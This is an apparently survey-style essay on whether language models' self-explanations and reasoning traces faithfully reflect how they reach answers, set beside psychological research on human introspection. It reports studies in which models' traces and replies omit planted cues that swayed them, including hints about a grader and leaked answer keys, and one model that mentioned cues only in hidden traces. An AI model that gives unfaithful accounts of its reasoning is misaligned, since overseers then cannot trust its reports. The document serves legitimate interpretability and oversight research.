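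| Reports compared with fitted weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Instilled preferences, reports by the original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Instilled preferences, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Instilled preferences, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native preferences, before training on accurate reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Native preferences, after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

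The original models, which had not learned the characters' choices, reported the instilled weights with almost no accuracy, so common sense does not explain the 0.54 and 0.50. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) are sceptical of most claims that models can introspect, but in *Can LLMs Introspect?* they call this the most carefully controlled positive result in the literature.

They also note that the original models had seen none of the choices, which makes them closer to the 1977 observers who never saw the file than to the paid observers who watched all 100 choices. Anyone who collects enough of a model's choices can estimate how heavily it weighs each attribute, as Plunkett and colleagues did. The trained models knew more than an outsider reading a single conversation, but the study does not show that they knew more than an outsider who had studied their behavior.

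### How much the correlations show

A report as crude as Ana's can still score well. If weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, a model that gives every attribute the right sign and the same size will score 0.87. One that gets the sign right only four times in five, with its errors falling at random, will score about 0.52. So the correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 do not by themselves show that the models' reports reflected how much each attribute counted. The reports may have reflected only whether an attribute counted for or against an option, and not always correctly. Because the preferences were random, the models would still have had to learn this from the choices.

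The results for native preferences call for more caution. A model choosing a cereal for a character it has no training on probably uses common sense about what such a character would like, and it can use the same common sense to write its report. The report and the choice will then agree even if the report involves no access to the choice. Training on accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.7, so the benefit extended beyond the preferences the researchers had instilled. But the training may have taught the models to express common-sense preferences more exactly on a scale from −100 to 100. Researchers could check this by giving a different model the same training and asking it to estimate GPT-4o's native weights. If it did as well as GPT-4o, the improvement would not be evidence of privileged access.

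Plunkett and colleagues compare the models' best results with the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in people, and suggest that the two are similarly accurate. They also cite Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, as further evidence that people can report their weights. But 0.80 is an average of separate correlations for each person, while the models' figures pool the attributes of all 100 characters. Morris and colleagues also analyzed their pooled data, which allows a closer comparison. The standardized coefficients, which can be read much like correlations, were 0.65 and 0.74 for homes and 0.52 for films. On that measure, the models did about as well as people choosing films before they were trained to report their weights, and after the training they did about as well as people choosing homes. But the people had no such training,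 and their preferences were not random.

A correct weight also leaves much of the process unexplained. It describes how choices change when an attribute changes, but many different computations could produce the same pattern, just as two different methods of addition both give 95. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, accordingly class the study by Plunkett and colleagues among those in which researchers ask models about their outputs, not their internal mechanisms. The human results point to a similar gap, because people were much better at reporting their weights than at naming the method they had used.

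### Stored facts about oneself

The strongest doubt about the models is whether they were reporting on a decision. While learning to choose condos for Macbeth, a model might also have learned that Macbeth hates high ceilings, much as it had learned from the play that he murders a king. It could then correctly state the weight it gives ceiling height without any access to how it decides. Plunkett and colleagues raise this possibility and say that they did not test for introspection.

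Two of the researchers named this problem causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025). It occurs when an experimenter changes something inside a model and the model reports the change correctly, but the report does not depend on the thing that changed. For example, training a model to take risks may also teach it the sentence "I am risk-seeking." If it then lost its preference for risk, it would still describe itself that way. Morris and Plunkett compare this to a person who has read that people generally use a certain mental shortcut and, on that basis, correctly guesses that she used it too.

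Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for this dependence in Qwen3-32B, an open model whose internals they could examine. They trained it on the choices of 100 characters and tested it during training. At an early stage, its choices already fitted the intended weights well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with the weights fitted to its choices. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. A model can therefore learn to choose by a set of weights without learning to state them. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose about as well but never learned to report the instilled weights.

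The researchers then trained 32 pairs of models, both models in each pair on the same new character. One model started from the early stage and reported poorly, and the other started from the late stage and reported well. For each model, they estimated how much every part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between these two sets of estimates, where 1 means they match and about 0 means they are unrelated, averaged 0.34 for the models that reported well and 0.08 for those that reported poorly.

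They also switched off all the new parts except those that mattered most for one task, then tested the model on the other. In the models that reported accurately, restoring a given share of the training's effect took 8 to 12 times fewer parts. This is evidence that their choices and reports draw on some of the same stored preferences. If the model had stored separate information about each character for its reports, the parts needed for choosing should have helped little with reporting.

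However, all the accurate reporters started from a model with more training, so the greater overlap might be due to that training rather than to whatever makes reports accurate. Results also varied widely around the averages, and the measure cannot show whether any particular model's report is well grounded.

The same stored dislike of high ceilings could steer Macbeth's choice in one conversation and supply the answer about his attribute weights in another, without the model having observed itself deciding. Singh and colleagues would want evidence that the model monitors its own processing before calling this introspection. But the stored preference would be a better basis for a self-explanation than a general belief about what buyers like, because changing the preference would also change the report.

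The same question arises about people. A woman who says noise mattered to her may be recalling how she weighed the apartments, or she may be drawing on the same dislike of noise that guided her choices. Morris and colleagues' results fit either account.

### What this takes from the 1977 thesis

The home and film studies count against Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people report influences correctly only when their causal theory happens to fit. Observers also had theories about homes and films, and had a full record of the choices, but were still less accurate than the people who made them. The choosers' advantage was larger for films, where observers found the weights harder to guess. If the choosers had relied only on shared theories, they should have had no advantage in either case.

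The broader claim that introspective access is too weak to make reports generally reliable also needs a restriction, because it does not hold when people who have been asked to pay attention choose repeatedly between options whose attributes are listed. Evans Cameron (2026), in *Thinking About Thinking*, reviewed 108 studies published since 2016 and found that people are rarely completely unaware of how they make decisions, although some of that understanding may be unconscious and so would not help them answer a question.

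The original cases stand because the new studies did not test causes of that kind. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate nine attributes that were in plain view and that anyone would accept as reasons. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report such causes accurately. The position of a stocking on a table is a different kind of cause, and the new studies could not have detected a similar influence. The researchers shuffled the two options, excluded anyone who had picked the same side more than 80 percent of the time, and left position out of the equations they fitted. A person could therefore have rated all nine attributes correctly while slightly favoring the option on the right without knowing it.

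GPT-4o might likewise report Macbeth's weights fairly well and still not mention that a user's suggestion had changed its answer. Plunkett and colleagues note that they tested what models can report when given a list of factors, whereas most experiments with planted cues test what models mention unprompted.

Morris and colleagues propose an experiment that would combine the two kinds of cause. Subtle visual cues can change how people weigh attributes, in ways that people would find hard to guess. Researchers could add such cues to the choices between homes, estimate the weights with and without them, and ask people how their weighting had changed. Someone who relied on her long-standing tastes would describe her usual weights, so an accurate description of the shift would be much better evidence that she had observed her own decisions.

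## Whether an explanation helps an observer predict the next answer

When strangers can guess a person's reasons as accurately as she reports them, as in Nisbett and Bellows's study, her report is not evidence of privileged access. Researchers can run a related test on language models without knowing what caused an answer. They check whether reading a model's explanation helps an observer predict the model's next answer.

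### Predictions with and without the explanation

AI researchers use the term simulatability for how well an explanation helps readers predict what the model will do in a similar case. This differs from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) cites an earlier study in which people found models' explanations very convincing, but how convincing they were did not correlate with how well people could predict the models' behavior.

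Madsen and colleagues add that, in such tests, people may predict from what they know about the world and ignore the explanation.

A footnote in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes an explanation that does not give an observer enough information to predict the next answer. A model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that the bird weighs two grams and the pea one. To predict whether the model will also answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer needs to know what weight it would give for the bill, which the explanation does not mention.

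*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reduces this problem by scoring each observer twice, with and without the explanation, and by keeping the second question close to the first. Mayne, Kang and colleagues also designed the test to work on models that ignore planted cues. They report that Anthropic dropped its own cue test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 because newer models were no longer swayed by the cues.

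The test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers take a second case from the same data that differs in one or two details, such as the patient's age.
3. An observer, which is another language model, sees both cases and the first answer, and predicts the answer to the second case. It then predicts again with the explanation in view.
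4. The first model answers the second case, which shows whether the predictions were right.

The researchers ran this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with five observers and 7,000 pairs of cases. The pairs came from seven datasets on topics such as diabetes, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. The score is the normalized simulatability gain:

G = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

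A₀ is the observers' accuracy without the explanation, and A₁ is their accuracy with it. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.50 to 82.05 percent, so the gain is 0.0955/0.2750, or about 0.35. Observers made 275 errors per 1,000 predictions without the explanations and about 95 fewer with them.

On average, every model's explanations helped observers predict its next answer. The gains ran from 11 percent for Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model, to 37 percent for Gemma 3 4B, another small model. Very small models did worst, but beyond a modest size, larger or more capable models did not do consistently better. The gain depended more on the subject, averaging 42.8 percent on diabetes but only 6 percent on moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made the observers' predictions worse.

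Part of the gain comes from correcting a common error: without an explanation, the observers too often predicted that the altered detail would change the answer. Qwen3-32B made this error in 38.8 percent of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and in 20.4 percent when it had the explanation. The most accurate observer, Gemini 3 Flash, made it less often even without explanations, and they raised its overall accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, compared with nearly 12 for Qwen. Any sensible argument for the first answer might have reduced the error in the same way.

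### Explanations written by other models

To find out, the researchers replaced each explanation with one that a model from a different family had written after giving the same answer to the same question. The table shows the gains for the top three models in each family.

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
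| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, the models' own explanations helped observers predict answers better than substitutes from other models did, but the substitutes provided about nine-tenths of the gain. Even for GPT-5, where the difference was largest, the model's own explanations led to only about a dozen more correct predictions per 1,000. Another model could therefore have supplied most of what an observer learned from an explanation.

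One example shows where the remaining advantage can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized how recently she had joined, while Claude's cited her low salary, junior position, age and education. A second version of the case gave her more education and a longer time at the company. All five observers predicted GPT-5.2's new answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given Claude's.

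*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* treats the advantage as evidence of privileged access. Some of the advantage could come from models consulting their reasoning traces, but the Gemma 3 models do not write traces and still had a small advantage. Mayne, Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might have learned facts about itself during training without being able to observe its own reasoning.

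The comparison is also weak because the substitute explanation came from a model explaining its own answer, not the first model's matching answer. Two doctors can agree on a diagnosis for different reasons, so we wouldn't expect one doctor's reasons to be the best guide to the other's next diagnosis. The second model had also seen none of the first model's previous answers. A fairer comparison would use a model that had studied many of those answers before trying to explain a new one.

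In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) had already given outside observers that kind of information, though for predictions rather than explanations. They trained one model to predict its own behavior and a second model to predict the first one's. On tasks held back from training, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 70B predicted their own behavior better than the second models did. Binder and colleagues recognize that the first model might have started with memorized facts about itself, and that the second might have caught up with more examples. Even a real advantage would not show that a model can explain its answers, because it could correctly predict that it will answer B without being able to identify what causes that answer.

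### When every observer is wrong

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* classes between 5 and 15 percent of explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, the same principle still meant going straight, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same.

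The percentages probably overstate how often explanations mislead, because they include cases that the observers would have predicted wrongly anyway. Some errors also come from sampling, which can make a model answer the same question differently each time. The researchers had Qwen3-32B answer the same questions many times and calculated that an observer who knew its most likely answers would have reached a gain of only 77.8 percent. The actual gain for Qwen3-32B was 35.6 percent, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall. A fully faithful explanation would mention that the model had nearly given a different answer, but the researchers never saw one that did.

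In predictions of income, misleading explanations were more common when the second person differed in education or occupation, but no more common when they differed in race, sex or age. However, prediction is a poor way to detect small, consistent biases, which can still affect many people. Biases as small as those that Arcuschin and colleagues found in hiring leave most answers unchanged, so an observer who reads an explanation that omits race will usually still predict correctly.

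### The smallest change that would flip a decision

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reached a more negative result in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, where they asked models to supply the altered case themselves. Suppose a model judges that a 60-year-old man with a blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease. His doctor asks what would have to be different for the model to predict low risk, and it answers that his blood pressure would have to be 110. The doctor can test this by giving the model the altered case in a new conversation, and the claim is valid if the model then predicts low risk. But if a pressure of 125 would also have changed the prediction, the doctor has learned little about where the model's threshold is.

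To find the smallest sufficient change, Mayne and colleagues used cases with only two to four details and a limited set of values for each. In the income task, for example, 80 ages and 24 levels of education made 1,920 possible people. They asked seven models about every combination, which gave them a complete map of each model's decisions. They then measured how far each proposed change overshot:

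E = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

Here x is the original case, x′ is the model's altered case, and x* is the nearest case for which the model actually gives the other answer. The distance d is the average change across the details, with each change measured as a fraction of that detail's full range.

Suppose a model values a house below $1.5 million. The house has 2,500 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors. The nearest house it values above that price is the same except for an extra 3,000 square feet. Areas in the data run from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so the smallest change has a distance of (3,000/9,500)/4, or about 0.08. If the model instead proposes the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the distance is about 0.66, which is 0.58 more than necessary.

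OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in 46 percent of the cases where it had to raise the price above $1.5 million. Its changes always flipped its decision, but they overshot by an average of 16, 42 and 50 percent of the full span in the three tasks. Anyone who knows that big houses cost more could suggest the largest one, so a successful flip is not evidence that a model can identify its own decision rule.

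When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change that would flip the decision, the models usually changed too little. In the income task, the average share of changes that worked fell from 97 to 36 percent. No model found the smallest change more than 32 percent of the time in any task.

The models' decisions were stable enough to predict. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4 percent of its failed changes still failed under every wording. The best models could also handle the arithmetic, since o3 always identified the nearest of four cases in a separate test. In the 30 reasoning traces that the researchers reviewed, DeepSeek-R1 70B compared possible changes but never considered how it would answer the altered case, and it wrote as if another model would make the decision. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only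 from 21.4 to 23.3 percent.

These results are compatible with those of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, although the two studies tested different models. An observer who learns that a short time at the company counted against an employee can guess which way a longer time would shift the answer. That is often enough to predict the answer when someone else has supplied the second case. To name the smallest change that would change its answer, a model also needs to know how much more time would be enough.

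### Training explanations to follow behavior

Mayne and colleagues suspect that models are bad at predicting their own behavior because ordinary training never rewards it. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) rewarded it directly. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that included a line such as "Hint: A" and recorded its answers with and without the hint. They then trained it to state how removing the hint would change its answer.

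This training also changes how the model answers, so the recorded behavior goes out of date. Guo and colleagues limited the change by training the model to minimize:

L = X + λD

Here X measures how badly the model reproduces the recorded explanations, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its original and current answers, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The model's behavior still changed somewhat. When its old and new behavior called for different explanations, it gave the one that fitted its new behavior 79 percent of the time, even though all its training examples described the old behavior. The figure was 82 percent for moral judgments of stories from Reddit and 63 percent for refusals of users' requests. Without the second term, the model's behavior changed more and its explanations fitted the old behavior better.

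The explanations also extended to new behavior. Guo and colleagues taught the model answers to nonsense questions without teaching it any explanations for them. The model correctly predicted the effect of removing the hint on 90.5 percent of these questions, while a model that had not learned the nonsense answers did no better than chance. A fixed description of the model's behavior could not have produced this result, so it is some evidence against the causal bypassing that Morris and Plunkett warned about.

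Guo and colleagues also copied activations from one question into another, one position in the network at a time. Across positions, the effect of copying on the model's answer correlated with its effect on the explanation at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the second term. This suggests that answers and explanations use much of the same internal processing.

The model may have simulated its answer without the hint and reported the difference, since the question about the hint included the original multiple-choice question. Similarly, a diner might imagine a menu without prices to judge whether they influenced her order, and she may be right without remembering how she decided. Guo and colleagues claim only that the explanations match the behavior, and they trained and tested each model on a single kind of cue.

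### Supplying the missing fact

Some explanations imply a prediction. If a model rejects an option because a fact is missing, supplying the fact might change its answer. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested this on six small open models. The models chose among four or six candidates with short profiles, then named one they had ruled out and what its profile lacked.

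In one question, Llama-3.1-8B had to decide whether the director of *The Hole* or of *Nootrukku Nooru* died later. It chose *Nootrukku Nooru* and ruled out another film, *The Hole in the Wall*, because its profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence with a date of death to that profile and asked again in a new conversation. Llama switched to *The Hole in the Wall*, although the question was not about that film. Llama kept its original choice when Rastogi instead added an unrelated sentence of similar length, or added either sentence to the profile of a film that Llama had not mentioned.

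The overall results were less clear. Among about 380 questions with four candidates, only the missing fact moved the model to the rejected candidate in 25, and only the unrelated sentence did in 7, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the corresponding differences with six candidates, and with a second group of models, were not significant after Rastogi corrected for the number of comparisons.

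The strongest result came from adding a sentence unrelated to the stated reason. With six candidates, such a sentence moved the model's choice to the rejected candidate more often than the same sentence moved it to a candidate the model had not mentioned. On 36 questions, the sentence had this effect only for the rejected candidate, compared with 9 where it did so only for the unmentioned one. The rejected candidate was probably the runner-up, so a small disturbance may have been enough to change the choice.

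Even if adding the missing fact clearly changed the model's answer, that would not show why the model first rejected the candidate. The added sentence creates a new question, and the date may affect the new decision even if its absence did not affect the old one. If the model does not switch, the missing date could still have been one of several reasons for the rejection. About 32 percent of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the fact that the model had called missing.

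### Good predictions from a wrong description

An explanation can help an observer predict a model's answers and still misdescribe how the model produces them, because different processes can lead to the same answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described carrying the 1 when it explained its addition, but the network seems to have used another method. Someone who had never learned to add could use that description to predict nearly all of the model's answers to other small sums, so the normalized gain would be close to 1, the score for a perfectly faithful explanation. Someone who could already add would predict no better with the description than without it, so the score depends on what the observer already knows as well as on the explanation.

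An explanation can also name the wrong cause and still predict well, if that factor usually occurs together with the real cause. Suppose a model decides on loans by neighborhood but its explanations cite income. Since people in expensive neighborhoods tend to earn more, an observer who relies on income will often predict the decision correctly. The explanation will fail for high earners in poor neighborhoods and low earners in rich ones. The altered cases in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* come from real data, so they are realistic but may include few such people.

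A pattern of failed predictions is often more informative than a pattern of successes. If a shopper says she chose a pair of stockings because it was the sheerest, an observer will expect her to choose the same pair after someone rearranges the table. If she instead keeps taking whichever pair is on the right, sheerness does not explain her choices.

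## Reports made during the task: thinking aloud and reasoning traces

The shoppers explained their choice of stockings after they had made it. If they had talked while comparing the pairs, an experimenter would have heard some of their thoughts as they occurred, before anyone asked for reasons. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that such talk can be good evidence about thinking, even though answers to "why?" often are not. A language model that writes a reasoning trace before its answer seems to offer something similar, and many researchers treat traces as a record of how the model reasoned. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues looked at 1,000 recent papers that used such traces and estimated that 244 presented them as a way of interpreting the model.

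### Speaking, recoding and explaining

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, start from a simple picture of memory. Short-term memory holds what a person is attending to, which may be only about four items. Some of this passes into long-term memory, and the rest is soon lost. People can report a thought if it is still in one of these memories. If they never attended to something, they can only infer it.

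Ericsson and Simon therefore distinguish three demands that an experimenter can make:

- Speaking a thought that is already in words. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head might say "three fifteen" when she gets to 7 × 45.
- Recoding a thought into words, such as an image of where a puzzle piece would fit. This takes time, but she doesn't have to think of anything new.
- Explaining a thought, or reporting only thoughts of a certain kind. To say why she moved a piece, she may have to look for a reason that she did not have in mind when she moved it.

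When people only say their thoughts aloud or put nonverbal thoughts into words, what they say does not sound like an explanation. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) gives the example of someone multiplying 24 by 36, who might say "carry the 2," "fourteen," "one forty four," "let's see," "seven twenty." These fragments fit a method in which the person multiplies 4 by 36, carrying a 2 on the way to 144, and then multiplies 20 by 36 to get 720. Saying "carry the 2" during the calculation is much better evidence of carrying than the description of the school method that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave after answering 95.

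Ericsson and Simon trust speaking and recoding more than explaining because neither should change the course of a person's thinking. Explaining can change it, as shown by experiments with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In 1962, Gagné and Smith had some people state a reason for every move. These people needed fewer moves and did better on a harder version afterwards. A later experiment found the same benefit when people stated their reasons silently, so it came from looking for reasons, not from talking. The reasons may well have been accurate, but being asked for them had led people to solve the puzzle more deliberately.

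In contrast, Karpf (1973) compared 40 people who thought aloud with 20 who worked silently on problems about pairs of letters that differed in size, color and other features. The two groups solved about the same number, but those who thought aloud took about 50 percent longer, presumably because they had to put what they saw into words.

By 1980, only a handful of experiments had compared people who talked during a task with people who did it silently. In *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011), Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 such studies, with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had a correlation of −0.03 with performance, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than people who worked silently. Both kinds of talking tended to slow people down.

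This is good evidence that thinking aloud does not usually make people better or worse at a task. It is weaker evidence that their thinking stays the same, since people can get the same score by different methods. Ericsson was also testing his own theory, and other researchers have reported that talking can hurt performance when people recognize faces or solve puzzles that require sudden insight.

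### Why delay and general questions make reports worse

Someone who has just finished a short task still has some of it in short-term memory. Later she must rely on long-term memory, which many steps never reach because storing a new item takes 8 to 10 seconds of attention, by Ericsson and Simon's estimate. If she has done many similar problems, she may also mix them up and report a step from the wrong one.

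General questions also cause trouble, because a person asked "How did you do these tasks?" after fifty problems can answer from her knowledge of how one ought to do them, without remembering any. Ericsson and Simon similarly explain the inaccurate reports that Nisbett and Wilson collected: the experimenters asked for information that people had never attended to, so people inferred it. Both sides agree that those reports were theory-driven, but they disagree about what follows for other reports. The interviewers in the stocking experiment asked right away, so the main problem there was the request for a cause rather than delay.

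The wording of a question also affects how strong the answer is as evidence. If an experimenter asks, "Did you use X as a subgoal?", a person can say yes without remembering anything. If the experimenter asks which subgoals she used, if any, she has to name them herself. The evidence is stronger still if she mentions X unprompted while recounting what she did. So the people who admitted under persistent questioning that Maier's swinging cord had helped them gave weak evidence, even when they were right.

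Thinking aloud leaves a lot out. When people practice a task, its steps become faster and stop passing through short-term memory, so an expert may have less to report than a beginner. Ericsson and Simon describe a 1935 experiment in which people solved a long series of anagrams that all scrambled the letters in the same order. When an anagram had more than one solution, people chose the one that fitted the pattern but did not report noticing it. Adults who add 3 and 2 can report only 5, whether they remember the answer or count very quickly.

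A shopper who thought aloud would probably not mention position either. But she might say, "This one's nice, that one's smoother, oh, this one's even better," and choose the last pair. An experimenter who listened to many such recordings could notice that shoppers kept preferring the pair they had looked at most recently, which would be evidence of an influence none of them had mentioned.

### One sum, before and after the answer

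Suppose a language model has to multiply 24 by 36, and it writes a reasoning trace before answering 864: 36 × 4 = 144, 36 × 20 = 720, and 144 + 720 = 864. Because the model computes each token from the text before it, it can use the written 144 and 720 when it works out the total. Researchers can test whether it does by changing 144 to 154, deleting everything after it, and letting the model continue. If the model relies on the trace, it will answer 874.

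In another conversation, the model answers 864 straight away. When the user asks how it got there, it writes the same three sums. Changing 144 to 154 in this explanation cannot affect the answer, because the model has already given it. Only the reasoning trace could have helped produce the 864, even if the explanation matches it word for word.

However, a model may work out an answer internally and write a trace that has no effect on it. Barez and colleagues describe a trace that gives the long side of a triangle as 16 and later, without comment, uses the correct value of 13. Following the written steps would have given the wrong perimeter, so the model must have found the 13 in a way the trace does not show. People who think aloud rarely correct their slips of speech either, so one uncorrected error is not a reason to dismiss a whole trace.

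Many recent commercial models show users only a summary of the reasoning trace. Some systems also remove the trace from the conversation before the user's next message, so the model cannot consult it when the user asks for an explanation.

### How often traces credit a cue

Reasoning traces often leave out a cue that changed the model's answer, even though the trace comes before the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this on two models trained to reason at length. They planted six types of cue in multiple-choice exam questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain option. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39 percent. The traces that omitted the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity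 does not explain the omissions.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on twelve models that anyone can download, using 498 questions on subjects from law to graduate-level physics. Each of the six cues pointed to a wrong answer. One was the professor's opinion. The others were a claim that the model had given this answer before, an answer key hidden in the question's formatting, a remark about which answer the automatic grader would mark correct, a supposedly stolen answer, and the placement of the suggested answer in the first position. Young counted a model as influenced if it gave a different answer without the cue and switched to the suggested one with it. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the trace had relied on the cue.

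The table shows the four models that the cues influenced most and the four that they influenced least.

| Model | Switched to the suggested answer | Trace credited the cue after a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.6% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 74.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 36.8% | 56.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 34.0% | 81.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 26.3% | 56.9% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 24.9% | 60.9% |
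| Seed-1.6-Flash | 22.4% | 39.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.2% | 73.1% |

Across all twelve models, the cue appeared as a reason in the traces for 69.7 percent of 10,276 switches. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest rate, at 89.9 percent. Larger models did not consistently have higher rates.

Qwen's traces credited the cue far more often than Seed's, but cues also changed Qwen's answers twice as often. As a result, both models changed their answers without crediting the cue on about one question in seven (the share of switches multiplied by the share of traces that left the cue out). MiniMax did so on about one in eighteen.

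In their traces, models credited the stolen answer 79.4 percent of the time and the remark about the grader 77.7 percent, but the professor's opinion only 53.9 percent and the model's supposed earlier answer 35.5 percent. Young suggests that training encourages models to point out rule-breaking, whereas admitting that they deferred to someone conflicts with their training to reason independently. Models may also credit the stolen answer more often just because it is stranger to find in an exam question.

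Some of the traces counted as omitting the cue's influence may have left nothing out. Young compared one answer with the cue to one without it, and did not correct for switches that would have happened anyway. If a model's answer already varied between two options and matched the professor's by chance, the cue had not influenced it.

The results also depend heavily on how the researcher decides that a trace has acknowledged a cue. Young tried a second method, which first searched for telltale words and then used a panel of models to judge the remaining traces. When the cue was the professor's opinion, the measured rate of acknowledgment rose from 53.9 to 97.3 percent. Nearly every trace had mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 often did not classify the answer as depending on him. A reader of such a trace can tell that the model that wrote it noticed the opinion, but has to guess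 whether the opinion affected the answer.

Users who see only the final reply learn much less. A simple search for words connected with the cue found them in about 87.5 percent of traces but only 28.6 percent of replies. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the cue in 93 percent of its traces and none of its replies. Young describes this as suppression and compares it to a model behaving differently when there are signs it is being watched. But the replies may leave out the cue simply because the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and the trace already contained the long reasoning behind it.

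### Influence that a trace carries without naming it

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling a trace unfaithful just because it omits a cue. A trace has to compress a large computation into a few sentences, so it may accurately describe some steps while leaving out what prompted them. They started with three small models, whose traces omitted the cue in at least 80 percent of the cases where it had changed the answer. They then tested whether these traces still affected the answers.

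In one test, researchers replaced the whole trace with an ellipsis and asked the model to answer again. This changed more than 20 percent of the answers in many settings, and 60 percent for one model and cue, so the answers that changed had depended on the trace's content.

Another test separates two ways in which a cue can affect an answer. It can act directly, or it can change the trace, which then changes the answer. Let p be the probability of the suggested answer:

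Direct effect = p(cue, old trace) − p(no cue, old trace)

Indirect effect = p(no cue, new trace) − p(no cue, old trace)

The model wrote the old trace without the cue and the new trace with it. Suppose the suggested answer has a probability of 10 percent with the old trace and no cue. Adding the cue but keeping the old trace raises the probability to 30 percent, so the direct effect is 20 percentage points. Using the new trace without the cue raises it from 10 to 60 percent, so the indirect effect is 50 points. In this example, the cue works mostly through the reasoning it led the model to write.

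Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor's opinion had an indirect effect in all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces did not mention him. The direct effect was usually larger when the question's formatting gave away the answer, while the indirect effect was usually larger when the cue was a black square next to the right answer in each worked example. Results for two bigger models were more mixed. Qwen-3-32B's traces made the suggested answer less likely when the cue was in the formatting.

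The earlier experiments on biased prompts left open the possibility that a cue leads a model to write a mistaken argument, which then leads it to the wrong answer. These results support that possibility. Even so, a rejected loan applicant would want to know what had biased the argument against him, and he could not find that out from the trace.

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that many of these traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful, and that the cue would often turn up if the model had more attempts at explaining its answer. They had the models answer each question 128 times and estimated the probability that at least one of k traces mentions the cue:

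F = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of runs that switched to the suggested answer, m is the number of those runs whose traces mention the cue, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. When the cue was the professor's opinion, this probability rose to almost 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B when k was 16, but it stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. It barely rose with the other cues.

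When F is calculated over many traces, it overstates how often a user would see the cue mentioned. If 100 runs switch and only 10 of their traces mention the professor, F is 0.10 for a single trace but about 0.84 for 16. The user reads one trace, which omits the professor nine times out of ten. Zaman and Srivastava reply that if mentions were random, F would have risen for every type of cue. But even if mentions were random, F would stay flat for any cue that the models almost never mention.

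The estimate is even less certain because the model that Zaman and Srivastava used to detect mentions was unreliable. Only 36 percent of the traces it flagged contained a real mention, and it missed 69 percent of the real mentions. The more traces it checks for a question, the more likely it is to flag at least one by mistake. This problem affects the ellipsis test less, because the result held when the researchers kept only traces without any words from the cue.

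### Do newer models still follow cues?

A cue test works only if cues change the model's answers. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic reported that Opus 4 used cues much less than earlier models did, and in some settings hardly at all. In the cards for more recent models, Anthropic says it has no workable test dedicated to whether reasoning is faithful, because its best tests depended on bad behavior that newer models rarely show. The lack of such a test leaves open how informative the traces are.

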